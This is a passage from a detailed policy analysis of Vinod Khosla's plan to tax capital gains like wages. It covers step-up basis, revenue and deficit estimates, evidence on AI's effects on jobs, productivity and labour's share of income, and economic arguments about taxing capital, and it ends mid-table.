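Congress enacted carryover basis in 1976 to replace step-up, but repealed it in 1980 before it took effect. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, cites a 2024 Congressional Budget Office estimate that carryover basis would raise almost $200 billion over ten years, or about $20 billion a year. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness puts the revenue lost to step-up at $44 billion to $54 billion, apparently each year. Carryover basis would recover less than that because many heirs would keep what they inherited.

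A higher capital gains rate would raise more revenue if gains were also taxed at death. In Ricco's analysis of President Biden's plan, taxing gains at death increased the ten-year revenue from a higher rate by $146 billion. Khosla's rate would apply to more people, so the difference would probably be larger.

Defenders of step-up argue that it spares heirs from paying both estate tax and capital gains tax on the same asset. The Tax Foundation has modelled a swap in which a tax on gains at death replaces both step-up and the estate tax. It expects Americans to save less as a result, and foreign investors to supply more of the country's capital and receive more of the returns. The swap would also raise less revenue than ending step-up and keeping the estate tax.

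### The $116 trillion of gains

Gioino supported Khosla's plan by noting that American households accrued about $116 trillion of capital gains from 1954 to 2021 and reported less than a fifth of that on tax returns. She suggested that the plan might reach income the government had never taxed.

The figure comes from *The Distribution of Capital Gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2024), which compares the total from the Federal Reserve's national accounts of household wealth with the gains on tax returns.

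| What happened to the gains, 1954–2021 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owners had not realised them | $72 trillion |
| Taxpayers realised and reported them | $20 trillion |
| Pension funds and nonprofits held them, free of capital gains tax | $18 trillion |
| The law excluded them, as with many home sales | $6 trillion |
| **Total** | **$116 trillion** |

Equal rates would apply only to gains like the $20 trillion in the second row. To reach the $72 trillion, Congress would have to change how gains are treated at death or tax them before owners sell. Campbell and colleagues also argue that raising substantial revenue will require closing one or more of three loopholes: step-up, gifts of appreciated property to charity, and the rule that gains are taxed only on sale.

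The government will still tax some of the $72 trillion, because some owners will sell later. In a summary of the work, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research finds capital gains are highly concentrated and hardly taxed*, the researchers say they cannot tell how much of the rest will ever be taxed, but they expect much of it to escape. About $14 trillion of the unrealised total arose in 2021, an exceptional year for share and house prices, and some of that vanished when markets fell in 2022. The total also adds dollars from different decades without adjusting for inflation, so recent years dominate it.

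According to the same study, the government collected $379 billion in tax on capital gains in 2021, about 18 percent of the $2.1 trillion in gains that taxpayers reported. To raise Khosla's $400 billion on top of that, it would have had to more than double its revenue from the tax.

Fox and Liscow, by contrast, would raise rates on the income that the top 1 percent already pay tax on before doing anything about loans. They calculate that the income tax covers about 60 percent of that group's economic income, a measure that includes unrealised gains. This figure does not contradict Campbell and colleagues, because it includes salaries, dividends and business profits as well as gains. Fox and Liscow would also raise rates on ordinary income, which Khosla would leave alone. They do want to reform step-up, which they call "indefensible".

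### Homes and family farms

Khosla's exemption for homes should cost nothing compared with present law, which already lets a seller exclude the first $250,000 of gain on a main home, or $500,000 for a couple. Khosla wrote in his June op-ed, reposted by Kritik Bakis, that such carve-outs "should continue". The revenue estimates for equal rates do not count the excluded gains. He has not asked for a higher limit, which would reduce revenue.

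The exclusion is still expensive. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the law excluded about $300 billion of gains in 2021, including some on rental property and small businesses as well as homes. Taxing all of these gains at the 18 percent average rate would have raised about $54 billion.

The farm exemption would be new, although Khosla's wording implies that it already exists. Federal law gives farm families several ways to delay or reduce tax on their land, but no general exemption for gains when they sell it. American farmland and farm buildings are worth roughly $3.5 trillion. If owners sold 1 percent of that each year and half of the price was gain, the taxable gain would be $17.5 billion a year. Sparing those sellers the rate increase would cost about $3 billion a year, and exempting them completely would cost about $7 billion. Both costs would grow if wealthy investors bought land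 to qualify. Khosla limits the exemption to "legitimate" family farms but doesn't define them.

### Do the plans balance?

The low estimate below uses the Tax Foundation's forecast for equal rates. The middle one uses the long-run response that Agersnap and Zidar found, and the high one assumes investors don't respond at all. The figures for loss carryforwards, partnerships and farms are rough assumptions, since no one seems to have costed them. The table combines Khosla's February and June lists, which is more generous to him than using either list alone.

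| Billions of dollars a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 14 | 115 | 280 |
| Tax on borrowing | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Ending loss carryforwards and the partnership exception | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Farm exemption | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Total from Khosla's changes** | **19** | **132** | **315** |
| Ending step-up, which he has not proposed | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total with step-up ended** | **39** | **167** | **365** |

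The March exemption would cost $277 billion on 2022 returns and perhaps $340 billion today. The June refunds would cost about $150 billion.

| Surplus or shortfall, billions of dollars a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| March plan, cost of $277 billion | −258 | −145 | +38 |
| March plan, cost of $340 billion | −321 | −208 | −25 |
| June plan after full refunds | −131 | −18 | +165 |
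| March plan, cost of $277 billion, step-up ended | −238 | −110 | +88 |
| March plan, cost of $340 billion, step-up ended | −301 | −173 | +25 |
| June plan after full refunds, step-up ended | −111 | +17 | +215 |

Khosla told the Hill and Valley Forum that equal rates alone would make the March plan "tax neutral" (Fortune 2026). That would be true only if investors did not respond to the change and the exemption cost no more than it would have in 2022. Ending the other tax breaks would leave only slightly more room for investors to respond. Using the middle figures for those breaks and the lower cost for the exemption, equal rates would still have to raise $260 billion, or 93 percent of the static estimate, which assumes no response. Ending step-up as well would lower that to $225 billion, or 80 percent, still about twice the middle estimate of what equal rates would raise. If everyone could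 deduct $100,000, at a cost of roughly $815 billion, the plan would fall far short of revenue neutrality in every column.

The June plan is harder to unbalance, because any shortfall in revenue would come out of the refunds, unless Congress had promised workers a fixed payment. On the low estimate, workers would get at most $19 billion a year and nobody would get a refund. On the middle estimate, workers could get up to $132 billion, but only if the refunds were cancelled. The high estimate is the only one on which revenue would cover every refund and leave a large sum for workers. That sum, $165 billion, is about half of the $325 billion that Khosla's own figures imply.

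These totals leave out the compute levy, which would start after 2030. If the levy raised the $150 billion to $200 billion a year that Khosla expects, the plan would cover full refunds under the middle estimate and have $132 billion to $182 billion left for displaced workers. The June plan therefore depends heavily on the levy, but Khosla has not specified what it would tax or who would pay it.

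## Is AI moving income from workers to owners of capital?

Labour's share of American business output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI is probably not the main reason. The share was falling long before generative AI, and in the first half of 2026 it fell mostly because prices rose faster than pay. AI's clearest effect on jobs is that employers hire fewer young people for office work, which is far from the collapse in wages that Khosla predicts. If wages did collapse, the government could lose more in payroll tax alone than Khosla expects to raise from capital gains. The falling prices he predicts would also shrink those capital gains.

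### Khosla's forecast

Khosla expects AI to be able to do 80 percent of all jobs from about 2030. In the March interview quoted in Shontell (2026), *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor*, he said that labour makes up $15 trillion of US GDP and that this "will mostly go away". The $15 trillion figure is about right, at roughly 45 percent of GDP. The 80 percent figure is less precise, since Khosla restated it as two-thirds in the same sentence in the version of the quotation that Lichtenberg printed.

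He also expects prices to fall so far that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or perhaps $10,000, will buy more than $100,000 does today. For that to happen, prices would have to drop by 70 to 90 percent, or 8 to 15 percent a year until then. In July, Elon Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied that this would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

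AI's ability to do a job does not necessarily mean that the worker will lose out, though Khosla moves quickly from one to the other. A firm that could give a job to AI may keep the worker, who might get more done with AI's help. If the firm replaces the worker, that person may find another job at similar pay. Labour's share of income can also fall while wages rise, if output grows faster than pay.

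### What AI can do and how firms use it

The evidence is strongest for Khosla's claim about what AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites tests in which new models complete longer and longer software tasks. As an example of AI speeding up research, it cites the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. But Khosla's forecast includes farm and factory work, and automating that work also requires capable, cheap robots.

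Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, according to the same economists. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told a Chinese business outlet that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well and become much more productive (冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He said some have become less productive for now, because they hired people to experiment with AI but have not yet produced more.

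Khosla named radiologists among the workers AI would outperform. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD said that hospitals now want more radiologists, because AI helps each one read many more scans. Khosla could therefore be wrong about what happens to radiologists' jobs even if he is right about AI's skill at reading scans.

The consultancy McKinsey also separates what AI could do from what firms will adopt. Its September report, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations, roughly 7 percent of workers, may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. The economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, according to the report.

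These forecasts do not rule out Khosla's. Furman pointed out that businesses use only a small part of what existing models can do, so AI's effect on jobs could grow quickly even if the models stopped improving.

### Young workers and missing office jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, is the best-known study of AI and jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the first version, from August 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) discusses the study.

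The Stanford researchers adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, so struggling companies that stopped hiring altogether would not explain the result. Earlier overhiring in particular jobs still could, for example if firms hired too many junior programmers after the pandemic and then stopped.

Other research measured how many people start work in exposed occupations, rather than how many work there. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs*, a newsletter summary (The Intellectualist, 2026), reports that entry by workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 14 percent since 2022. It found no matching wave of layoffs.

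In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had mostly hired fewer new people rather than laying off existing staff.

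In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, the share barely changed. In the subtitle of its report on these figures, the Burning Glass Institute blames AI for reducing entry-level office jobs. But its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain some of the decline. White-collar employment was already falling in the spring of 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, which supports their caution.

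Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be small compared with Khosla's forecast. If each missing job would have paid $100,000, and none of those people had found other work, workers would have lost $150 billion a year, or 1 percent of the $15 trillion.

Other evidence suggests that some of the alarm is premature. Lichtenberg reported in March that demand for software engineers was 11 percent higher than a year earlier when the trading firm Citadel Securities rebutted a gloomy forecast. In the Fortune commentary *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation note that companies announcing AI layoffs were often in financial trouble or had overhired in 2021 and 2022. They add that American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025, and that about as many workers left their jobs.

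Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but that its overall effect on the labour market is small and mixed. They expect most of the change to come later.

### The official labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the labour share for nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. It divides workers' pay and benefits by the value of what these businesses produce. The latest figure is 52.7 percent (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). One percentage point of labour share is worth roughly $255 billion a year.

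BLS often revises the series. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) later reported that the first estimate for early 2026, 54.1 percent, was a record low, so BLS must have raised the 2025 figure in between. By August, BLS had cut the early 2026 estimate to 53.7 percent, according to GDN Online. The decline since 2025 is larger than these revisions, but a change of a few tenths of a point in one quarter means little.

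A simple formula helps to explain the decline:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

The labour share falls when pay rises more slowly than productivity and prices combined. BLS found that over the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose 3.5 percent, output per hour 2.1 percent and output prices 4.7 percent. Together these reduced the labour share by about 1.7 percentage points. If prices had risen 2 percent, as they had the year before, and pay and productivity growth had been unchanged, the share would have fallen by about 0.3 points.

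AI may have contributed to those price rises. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the price of memory chips and other equipment, and that software prices had also risen. These increases raised overall inflation. Oil may also have contributed, because traders in March expected weeks of disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and expensive oil raises American producers' profits.

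Neither explanation requires AI to replace workers. Total hours worked rose 0.2 percent over the year to the third quarter, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent. Income has shifted towards owners of capital mainly because businesses raised prices, rather than because they used less labour.

Another weakness of the series is that BLS cannot observe how much business owners earn for their own work, so it assumes they make the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. Successful consultants may earn far more for their work, and BLS counts the difference as income from capital.

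BLS also divides pay by gross output, which includes the money owners have to spend replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. Computers and software wear out quickly, so as businesses buy more of them, labour's share of gross output can fall without making owners any richer.

Bunn and Muresiano use net national income, which excludes this wear. They argue that workers' and owners' shares of it have stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving technology, and that speculation about AI is a poor reason to abandon established principles of taxation. Those shares can be stable even though the BLS series is at a record low. But the BLS series has declined for decades, which GDN Online attributes partly to weaker unions and globalisation, so a loss of bargaining power can reduce workers' share even without AI.

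### AI's effect on output so far

Khosla's forecast implies extremely fast productivity growth. If AI replaced 80 percent of workers and output stayed the same, each remaining worker would produce five times as much. Reaching that level in ten years would take productivity growth of about 17 percent a year. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, according to BLS.

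Some of that improvement may be due to AI, but probably not much. Furman said in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. In November, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

Furman also used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the effect of spending on AI. Building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because businesses import most of the equipment. Together with the stock market boom that came with it, this spending had raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. The simulation excludes productivity gains and job losses from using AI, but it shows that the investment boom has so far increased demand for workers.

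Carollo and colleagues think the faster productivity growth mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for changes in hours and in how intensively businesses use their resources. The economist Chad Syverson, in a paper for the research group EIG (2026), argues that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. He calculates that a lasting increase in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. That gain would be substantial, but far smaller than a fivefold increase.

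### What would break the historical pattern?

A common economic model describes how easily businesses can substitute machines for people with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If workers and owners of capital each earn what they add to output, then:

capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and c is a constant. As businesses accumulate capital, the shares stay the same if σ is 1. Labour's share rises if σ is less than 1, because machines need people to work with them, and falls if σ is more than 1.

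The table below shows what happens in this model if capital per worker quadruples and labour's share starts at 53 percent.

| σ | Labour share afterwards | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | +139% |
| 1 | 53% | +92% |
| 2 | 36% | +47% |

Wages rise in every case, even when labour's share of income falls by a third. Adding more machines cannot by itself produce the outcome Khosla describes, in which most labour income disappears.

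Wages can fall in models where production is a set of tasks and machines can take over some of them completely. In a simple version, customers always spend the same fraction of their money on each task. If AI took over 80 percent of human work, measured by its value, labour's share of income would fall by 80 percent, and total wages would fall unless output rose at least fivefold.

In the past, workers moved to tasks that machines could not do, including many that did not exist before. AI would break this pattern if it could learn the new tasks as quickly as people do and computing were cheap and plentiful. No employer would then pay a person much more than AI would cost for the same work.

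If some necessary tasks still required people, customers could spend more of their money on those tasks as everything else became cheaper, and the workers who did them could earn more. The 20 percent of jobs that Khosla leaves to people could therefore pay far more than 20 percent of today's labour income.

### Tax receipts if wages fell

Payroll tax would fall roughly in proportion to wages, and income tax would fall faster. The next table shows this for a single worker who now earns $120,000, using 2026 tax rates and assuming that anyone earning more than $100,000 gets none of the March exemption.

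| Wage | Employee's payroll tax | Income tax, present law | Income tax, March plan | Cost of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $9,180 | $17,570 | $17,570 | $0 |
| $96,000 | $7,344 | $12,290 | $0 | $12,290 |
| $60,000 | $4,590 | $5,020 | $0 | $5,020 |
| $24,000 | $1,836 | $790 | $0 | $790 |

If this worker's pay fell by 20 percent, the government would lose $5,280 of the worker's income tax under present law, but all $17,570 under the March plan. The exemption would act as insurance for the worker, whose take-home pay would fall by about $4,600 instead of $16,900.

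The exemption could therefore cost more if wages fell moderately, because some people would drop from above $100,000, where households pay far more tax, to below it. If wages fell severely, the exemption would cost little, because people without wages would owe no tax on wages anyway.

Payroll taxes raise about $1.7 trillion a year. If half of all wages disappeared, that revenue would fall by about $850 billion, more than double the $400 billion that Khosla expects from capital gains. Social Security, which already faces a 22 percent benefit cut in 2032, would run short of money much sooner.

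The government would recover some of this money if the lost wages became taxable profit. A worker earning $60,000 costs the employer $64,590, including the employer's payroll tax. Suppose AI could do the same job for almost nothing.

| Where the $64,590 goes | Federal tax, present law | Federal tax, March plan |
|---|---|---|
| To the worker, as before | $14,200 | $9,200 |
| To profit, and shareholders sell | $25,700 | $34,400 |
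| To profit, and shareholders do not sell | $13,600 | $13,600 |
| To customers, through lower prices | $0 | $0 |

In the rows for profit, the company is assumed to pay 21 percent corporate tax and its shares to rise in value by the remaining $51,000. If shareholders sell, they pay the top rate on that gain, and replacing the worker would increase federal revenue even under present law. If they keep the shares, the government collects slightly less than it did from the worker.

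The corporate tax might also take years to arrive. If the employer pays an AI company to do the work and that company spends the money on new data centres, it can immediately deduct much of the cost of the equipment. Bunn and Muresiano note that AI companies' high share prices do not yet reflect taxable profits, although investors who sell may still owe tax on their gains.

### Falling prices and taxable gains

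Khosla expects AI to make goods and services very cheap, and he also expects to raise a lot of money by taxing the gains of people who own AI companies. But if competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, those savings don't increase profits or push up share prices, so they create no gains to tax.

Falling prices would also leave real gains untaxed. Suppose an investor buys shares for $100,000 today and consumer prices fall by 70 percent by 2040. If the shares are still worth $100,000, they will buy more than three times as much as they do now. The investor will be much richer but have no capital gain to report, so equal rates would raise no revenue from those shares.

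Khosla could be partly right about both if AI made some things cheap while its owners kept strong profits on others. Land, electricity or computer chips might rise in value as services became cheaper. The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation and would try to prevent a general fall in prices. If it failed, the federal debt would become much harder to repay, because it is fixed in dollars. A 70 percent fall in prices would more than triple the debt's real value.

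Investors seem to expect large profits from AI. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's launch, and their combined value has more than tripled. But share prices reflect many years of expected profits, and much of the gain therefore comes when investors first expect AI to succeed. Owners of these shares could sell before Khosla's higher rate took effect. Later gains might be smaller, even if profits stayed high and wages never recovered.

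Capital gains could also disappear along with jobs. In February, Citrini Research published a hypothetical scenario in which AI pushes unemployment to 10.2 percent in 2028 and the stock market falls 38 percent from its peak, partly because machines do not buy what workers used to buy. The government would then lose revenue from wages and capital gains at the same time. Lichtenberg contrasted this scenario with Khosla's more hopeful account of the same changes.

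### A fixed threshold of $100,000

If Khosla is right that $10,000 to $30,000 will buy as much in 2040 as $100,000 does today, a threshold fixed at $100,000 would then be worth between $333,000 and $1 million in today's money. Someone could live very comfortably and owe no income tax. To keep the threshold's present value, Congress would have to lower it to between $10,000 and $30,000, and voters would probably see that as a tax increase.

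For now, consumer prices are rising, by about 3.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. If they keep rising and the threshold stays fixed, some workers whose pay has only kept up with inflation will lose the exemption.

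## Should investment gains be taxed like wages?

Khosla is probably right that the United States no longer needs low rates on gains to attract investment, and in the Tax Foundation's model, equal rates shrink the economy only slightly. But he goes too far in claiming that no principled argument for lower rates survives. Corporations pay tax before their shareholders do, part of many gains is only inflation, and a higher rate would discourage investors from selling old assets. Congress could address each problem more precisely than by lowering the rate on every gain, but Khosla's plan does not. Equal rates would also do very little to stop companies replacing workers with machines, because the tax applies when investors sell shares, not when companies buy equipment.

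### Khosla's argument

In his June op-ed, reposted by Kritik Bakis, Khosla writes that the tax code suits a world in which "capital needs encouragement". According to Capital Brief, he told The Wall Street Journal that investment was once scarce but "We don't have that problem today". At the Hill and Valley Forum in March, he said that AI "will favor capital over labor", and Fortune quoted him as concluding that the separate tax rate on gains is no longer justified.

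Khosla's account of why investment gains are taxed at lower rates is incomplete. Supporters also defend the lower rates as an allowance for corporate tax, inflation and lock-in (investors' reluctance to sell assets because selling triggers tax), and those reasons would still apply if investors had more money than they could use. His claim about AI is mostly a forecast, since AI has had only a limited effect on labour's share of income so far.

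Khosla accepts in the op-ed that the change would require the country to "sacrifice some capitalist efficiency to reduce suffering".

### Is investment still scarce?

The investor Nicolas Rohatyn, who also wants to tax gains at or near ordinary rates, supports Khosla on this point. Rohatyn notes that S&P 500 companies have spent more than $10 trillion buying back their own shares over the past decade, and argues that they did so because they lacked good investments at scale.

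Buybacks are weaker evidence of surplus capital than they seem, because shareholders who sell can invest the money in other companies. A buyback by an old firm may end up funding a new one. Investors have plenty of money, but AI companies have found a very large use for it in data centres.

A better test is whether a higher tax would reduce investment. Many shareholders would not pay the increase. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that American households and the nonprofits that serve them directly owned 37 percent of corporate equity in 2018, down from 58 percent in 1981. They treat the rest as belonging to funds and accounts that owe no further tax. If taxable investors bought fewer shares, pension funds and foreigners could buy more.

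The Tax Foundation, which generally opposes higher taxes on saving, expects that taxing capital gains and dividends at the same rates as wages would shrink both the capital stock and GDP by 0.1 percent in the long run. Employment would fall by the equivalent of 64,000 full-time jobs, or about 0.04 percent. Gross national product, which counts Americans' income rather than production in America, would fall by 0.3 percent, partly because Americans would save less. Some of these losses occur because the change would interact with the alternative minimum tax and raise marginal tax rates on work, a problem Congress could fix.

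In that model the new revenue reduces the deficit. Rohatyn would instead use it to cut taxes on wages, and expects the economy to grow because workers spend more of a windfall than investors do. Extra spending raises output only if the economy has idle workers and factories; otherwise it mostly raises prices. A tax cut could also encourage people to work more, although a cliff at $100,000 would discourage anyone close to it.

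The libertarian Cato Institute's *Capital Gains Tax Threat* warns that investment would leave the country. It puts the combined federal and state rate on gains at about 28 percent, compared with an average of 18 percent in other high-income countries. Taxing gains like wages would raise the American rate to about 45 percent. But Americans owe the tax on gains from foreign shares as well as domestic ones, and most foreign investors owe no American tax when they sell shares in American companies. Cato's warning applies better to the corporate tax, which depends much more on where a company invests.

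Cato also cites studies in which higher taxes on gains reduce investment. But in a well-known study, the economist Danny Yagan found no effect of a 2003 tax cut on investment or employees' pay. The cut lowered the top rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 percent and the top rate on gains from 20 to 15 percent. Yagan compared corporations whose shareholders benefited with similar businesses whose owners did not. He studied established companies and a cut mainly to dividend taxes, so the result is much less informative about start-ups.

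### Corporate tax

For top earners, the existing gap between tax rates on wages and investment gains nearly disappears if corporate tax is included. The table compares the tax on $100 that a company spends on a highly paid employee with the tax on $100 that it earns as profit and keeps. The kept profit raises the value of the company's shares by the amount left after corporate tax. The wage figure includes both the employer's and the employee's Medicare tax.

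| Use of $100 | Total federal tax |
|---|---|
| Wages | $40.20 |
| Profit, shareholder sells, present law | $39.80 |
| Profit, shareholder sells, equal rates | $53.20 |
| Profit, shareholder never sells | $21.00 |

On these figures, the present rate taxes a shareholder who sells about as heavily as an employee, and Khosla's change would tax the shareholder more heavily.

But many gains come from assets that aren't subject to corporate tax. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the corporations subject to the tax earned 61 percent of corporate profits in 2018, down from 93 percent in 1980. Owners of other businesses pay tax on the profits directly, but still get the lower rate when they sell, as do people who sell land. The corporations that owe the tax paid an average of 17.5 percent in 2018, below the official rate of 21 percent.

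A low rate on all gains is a poor remedy for double taxation, because investors get the low rate even when the company has paid no corporate tax. Congress could instead tax gains as ordinary income and give shareholders credit for corporate tax already paid, as Australia does for dividends. Khosla has not suggested a credit, so his plan would fix the undertaxing of gains from companies that paid no tax but would overtax gains from companies that did.

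### Inflation and delay

Taxing investment gains at the same rates as wages could take more than all of a small real gain. An asset bought for $10,000 and sold for $15,000 after 30 percent inflation has a real gain of $2,000. At today's top rate, the tax is $1,190, or about 60 percent of the real gain. At 40.8 percent, it would be $2,040.

Inflation matters much less for the shares Khosla has in mind. If the same asset had risen to $100,000, a 40.8 percent tax would take about 42 percent of the real gain. Savers pay ordinary rates on their bank interest, including the part that only offsets inflation. Inflation is a good reason to index gains, and perhaps interest too, but it does not justify a lower rate on a founder's gains.

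Investors also benefit from not paying tax until they sell. If an investor sells shares after they have grown by 7 percent a year for 20 years, a 40.8 percent tax on the gain costs as much as a yearly tax of about 27 percent on the growth, because the unpaid tax stays invested. At today's 23.8 percent, the equivalent is about 15 percent. So even if the official rates were identical, long-held gains would be taxed more lightly than interest.

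### Old investments and new ones

Lock-in reduces tax revenue, and it also keeps money in old companies when it could finance new ones. An investor might hold shares that were bought for almost nothing, are now worth $100,000, and should grow by 6 percent a year for ten years. Switching to another investment would mean paying tax now and having less to invest. The table gives the yearly return the new investment would need to match the old one.

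| Investor's plan | Top rate of 23.8% | Top rate of 40.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Sell in ten years anyway | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Leave the investment to heirs in ten years | 8.9% | 11.7% |

At the higher rate, an investor who planned to leave everything to heirs would keep an old business growing 6 percent a year and turn down a new one expected to grow 11 percent.

Rohatyn replies that more and more owners cannot choose when to sell. A takeover forces shareholders to realise their gains, and private equity funds return money on their own schedule. This helps explain why some gains would still be taxed, but it does not apply to owners who can wait. Rohatyn would therefore raise rates and also reform step-up in basis and borrowing against gains. Ending step-up would remove much of the difference between the two rows of the table.

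### Founders and venture funds

A higher tax on investment gains could discourage people from starting companies. Suppose an engineer can earn $200,000 a year for five years, or take no salary and start a company with a one-in-ten chance of producing $15 million. The job pays about $745,000 over the five years after federal tax. Starting the company would leave the engineer with an average of about $1.14 million if the gain is taxed at 23.8 percent, and $890,000 at 40.8 percent. The company still comes out ahead on average, but by nearly two-thirds less, and a cautious person might no longer take the risk.

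Many founders pay neither rate on their first millions because federal law lets founders and early investors exclude gains on shares in qualifying small companies. For shares issued since July 2025, they can exclude up to $15 million, or ten times what they paid if that is more, after holding the shares for five years. The company's assets must not have exceeded $75 million when it issued the shares, and some industries do not qualify. With the exclusion, the engineer would keep the whole $15 million, and the average payoff would be $1.5 million.

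Khosla has not said whether he would keep this exclusion. He gives homes and family farms only as examples of what he would exempt, so he could exempt other assets too. Whether he keeps the exclusion matters more to most founders than the rate does. If he kept it, equal rates would affect only founders whose gains exceeded the limit. Without it, a founder who sold for $15 million would owe about $6.1 million instead of nothing.

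Rohatyn would keep a tax preference for early-stage investments. Without a dollar limit, it could exempt much of the money that Khosla wants to tax, because the founders and first backers of today's largest AI companies were once early-stage investors. A limit like the current one would protect ordinary start-ups and still leave the largest fortunes taxable.

Venture funds could probably still raise money if investment gains were taxed like wages. Pension funds and university endowments supply much of that money, and they pay little or no tax on gains. The change would mainly affect founders, wealthy individuals who invest directly, and fund managers such as Khosla.

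Other venture capitalists have attacked proposals that go further than Khosla's. In 2024 Marc Andreessen argued that President Biden's plan to tax the unrealised gains of people worth more than $100 million would make start-ups unworkable. A founder might owe tax on shares that nobody was yet willing to buy. Khosla's plan avoids that problem because it taxes gains only when assets are sold.

### If capital earns more, should it pay more?

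A shift of income towards capital would weaken federal revenue. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could raise yearly federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, but that the increase will be smaller if more of the growth goes to capital than to wages. This supports Khosla's general direction but does not show which tax on capital is best.

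The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, agree that governments could not keep relying on taxes on work if AI replaced most of it. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of output and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from about 42 percent of output when labour's share is 53 percent to less than 10 percent when labour's share is 10 percent.

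Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly by taxing consumption, because a tax on investment returns penalises people for waiting to spend. Suppose two people each have $1,000. One spends it now, and the other invests it at 5 percent for 20 years and then spends $2,653. If the government takes 20 percent of whatever each person spends, both lose a fifth. If it takes 20 percent of investment returns instead, the first person loses nothing and the second loses about 12 percent.

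A consumption tax also applies to existing fortunes when their owners spend them. In the model, the government pays everyone an equal amount from the proceeds, which makes the overall system progressive. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all current American taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent on top of prices. If evasion or politics kept the rate too low, they would add a tax on capital income as a second-best option.

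They make an exception for rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to persuade someone to invest. Taxing rents does not discourage investment. If Khosla would have put $50 million into OpenAI even with a 40.8 percent tax on his gain, the higher rate would only take more of an unusually large gain. But he could not have known how well the investment would do, and investors accept many failures in the hope of such successes. A tax on all gains falls not only on rents but also on rewards for risk and ordinary returns.

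Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that economists disagree about whether ordinary returns should go untaxed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites research in favour of taxing capital more as its share of income rises, especially capital that makes high earners more productive. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* recommends taxing capital income more effectively instead of creating a narrow AI tax. This is close to Khosla's view, though the centre's main concern is the national debt.

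Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital directly only in a more distant future, when AI systems produced most output and used much of it for their own growth. People would then consume too little of the economy's output for a consumption tax to work. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent.

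### Do taxes favour machines over workers?

"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?", a paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, concludes that it does. The paper measures the gap that taxes create between what a worker costs an employer and what the worker gets, and between what an investment earns and what investors keep. If a machine returns 10 percent a year and investors keep 9 percent, the effective tax rate is 10 percent.

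| | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|
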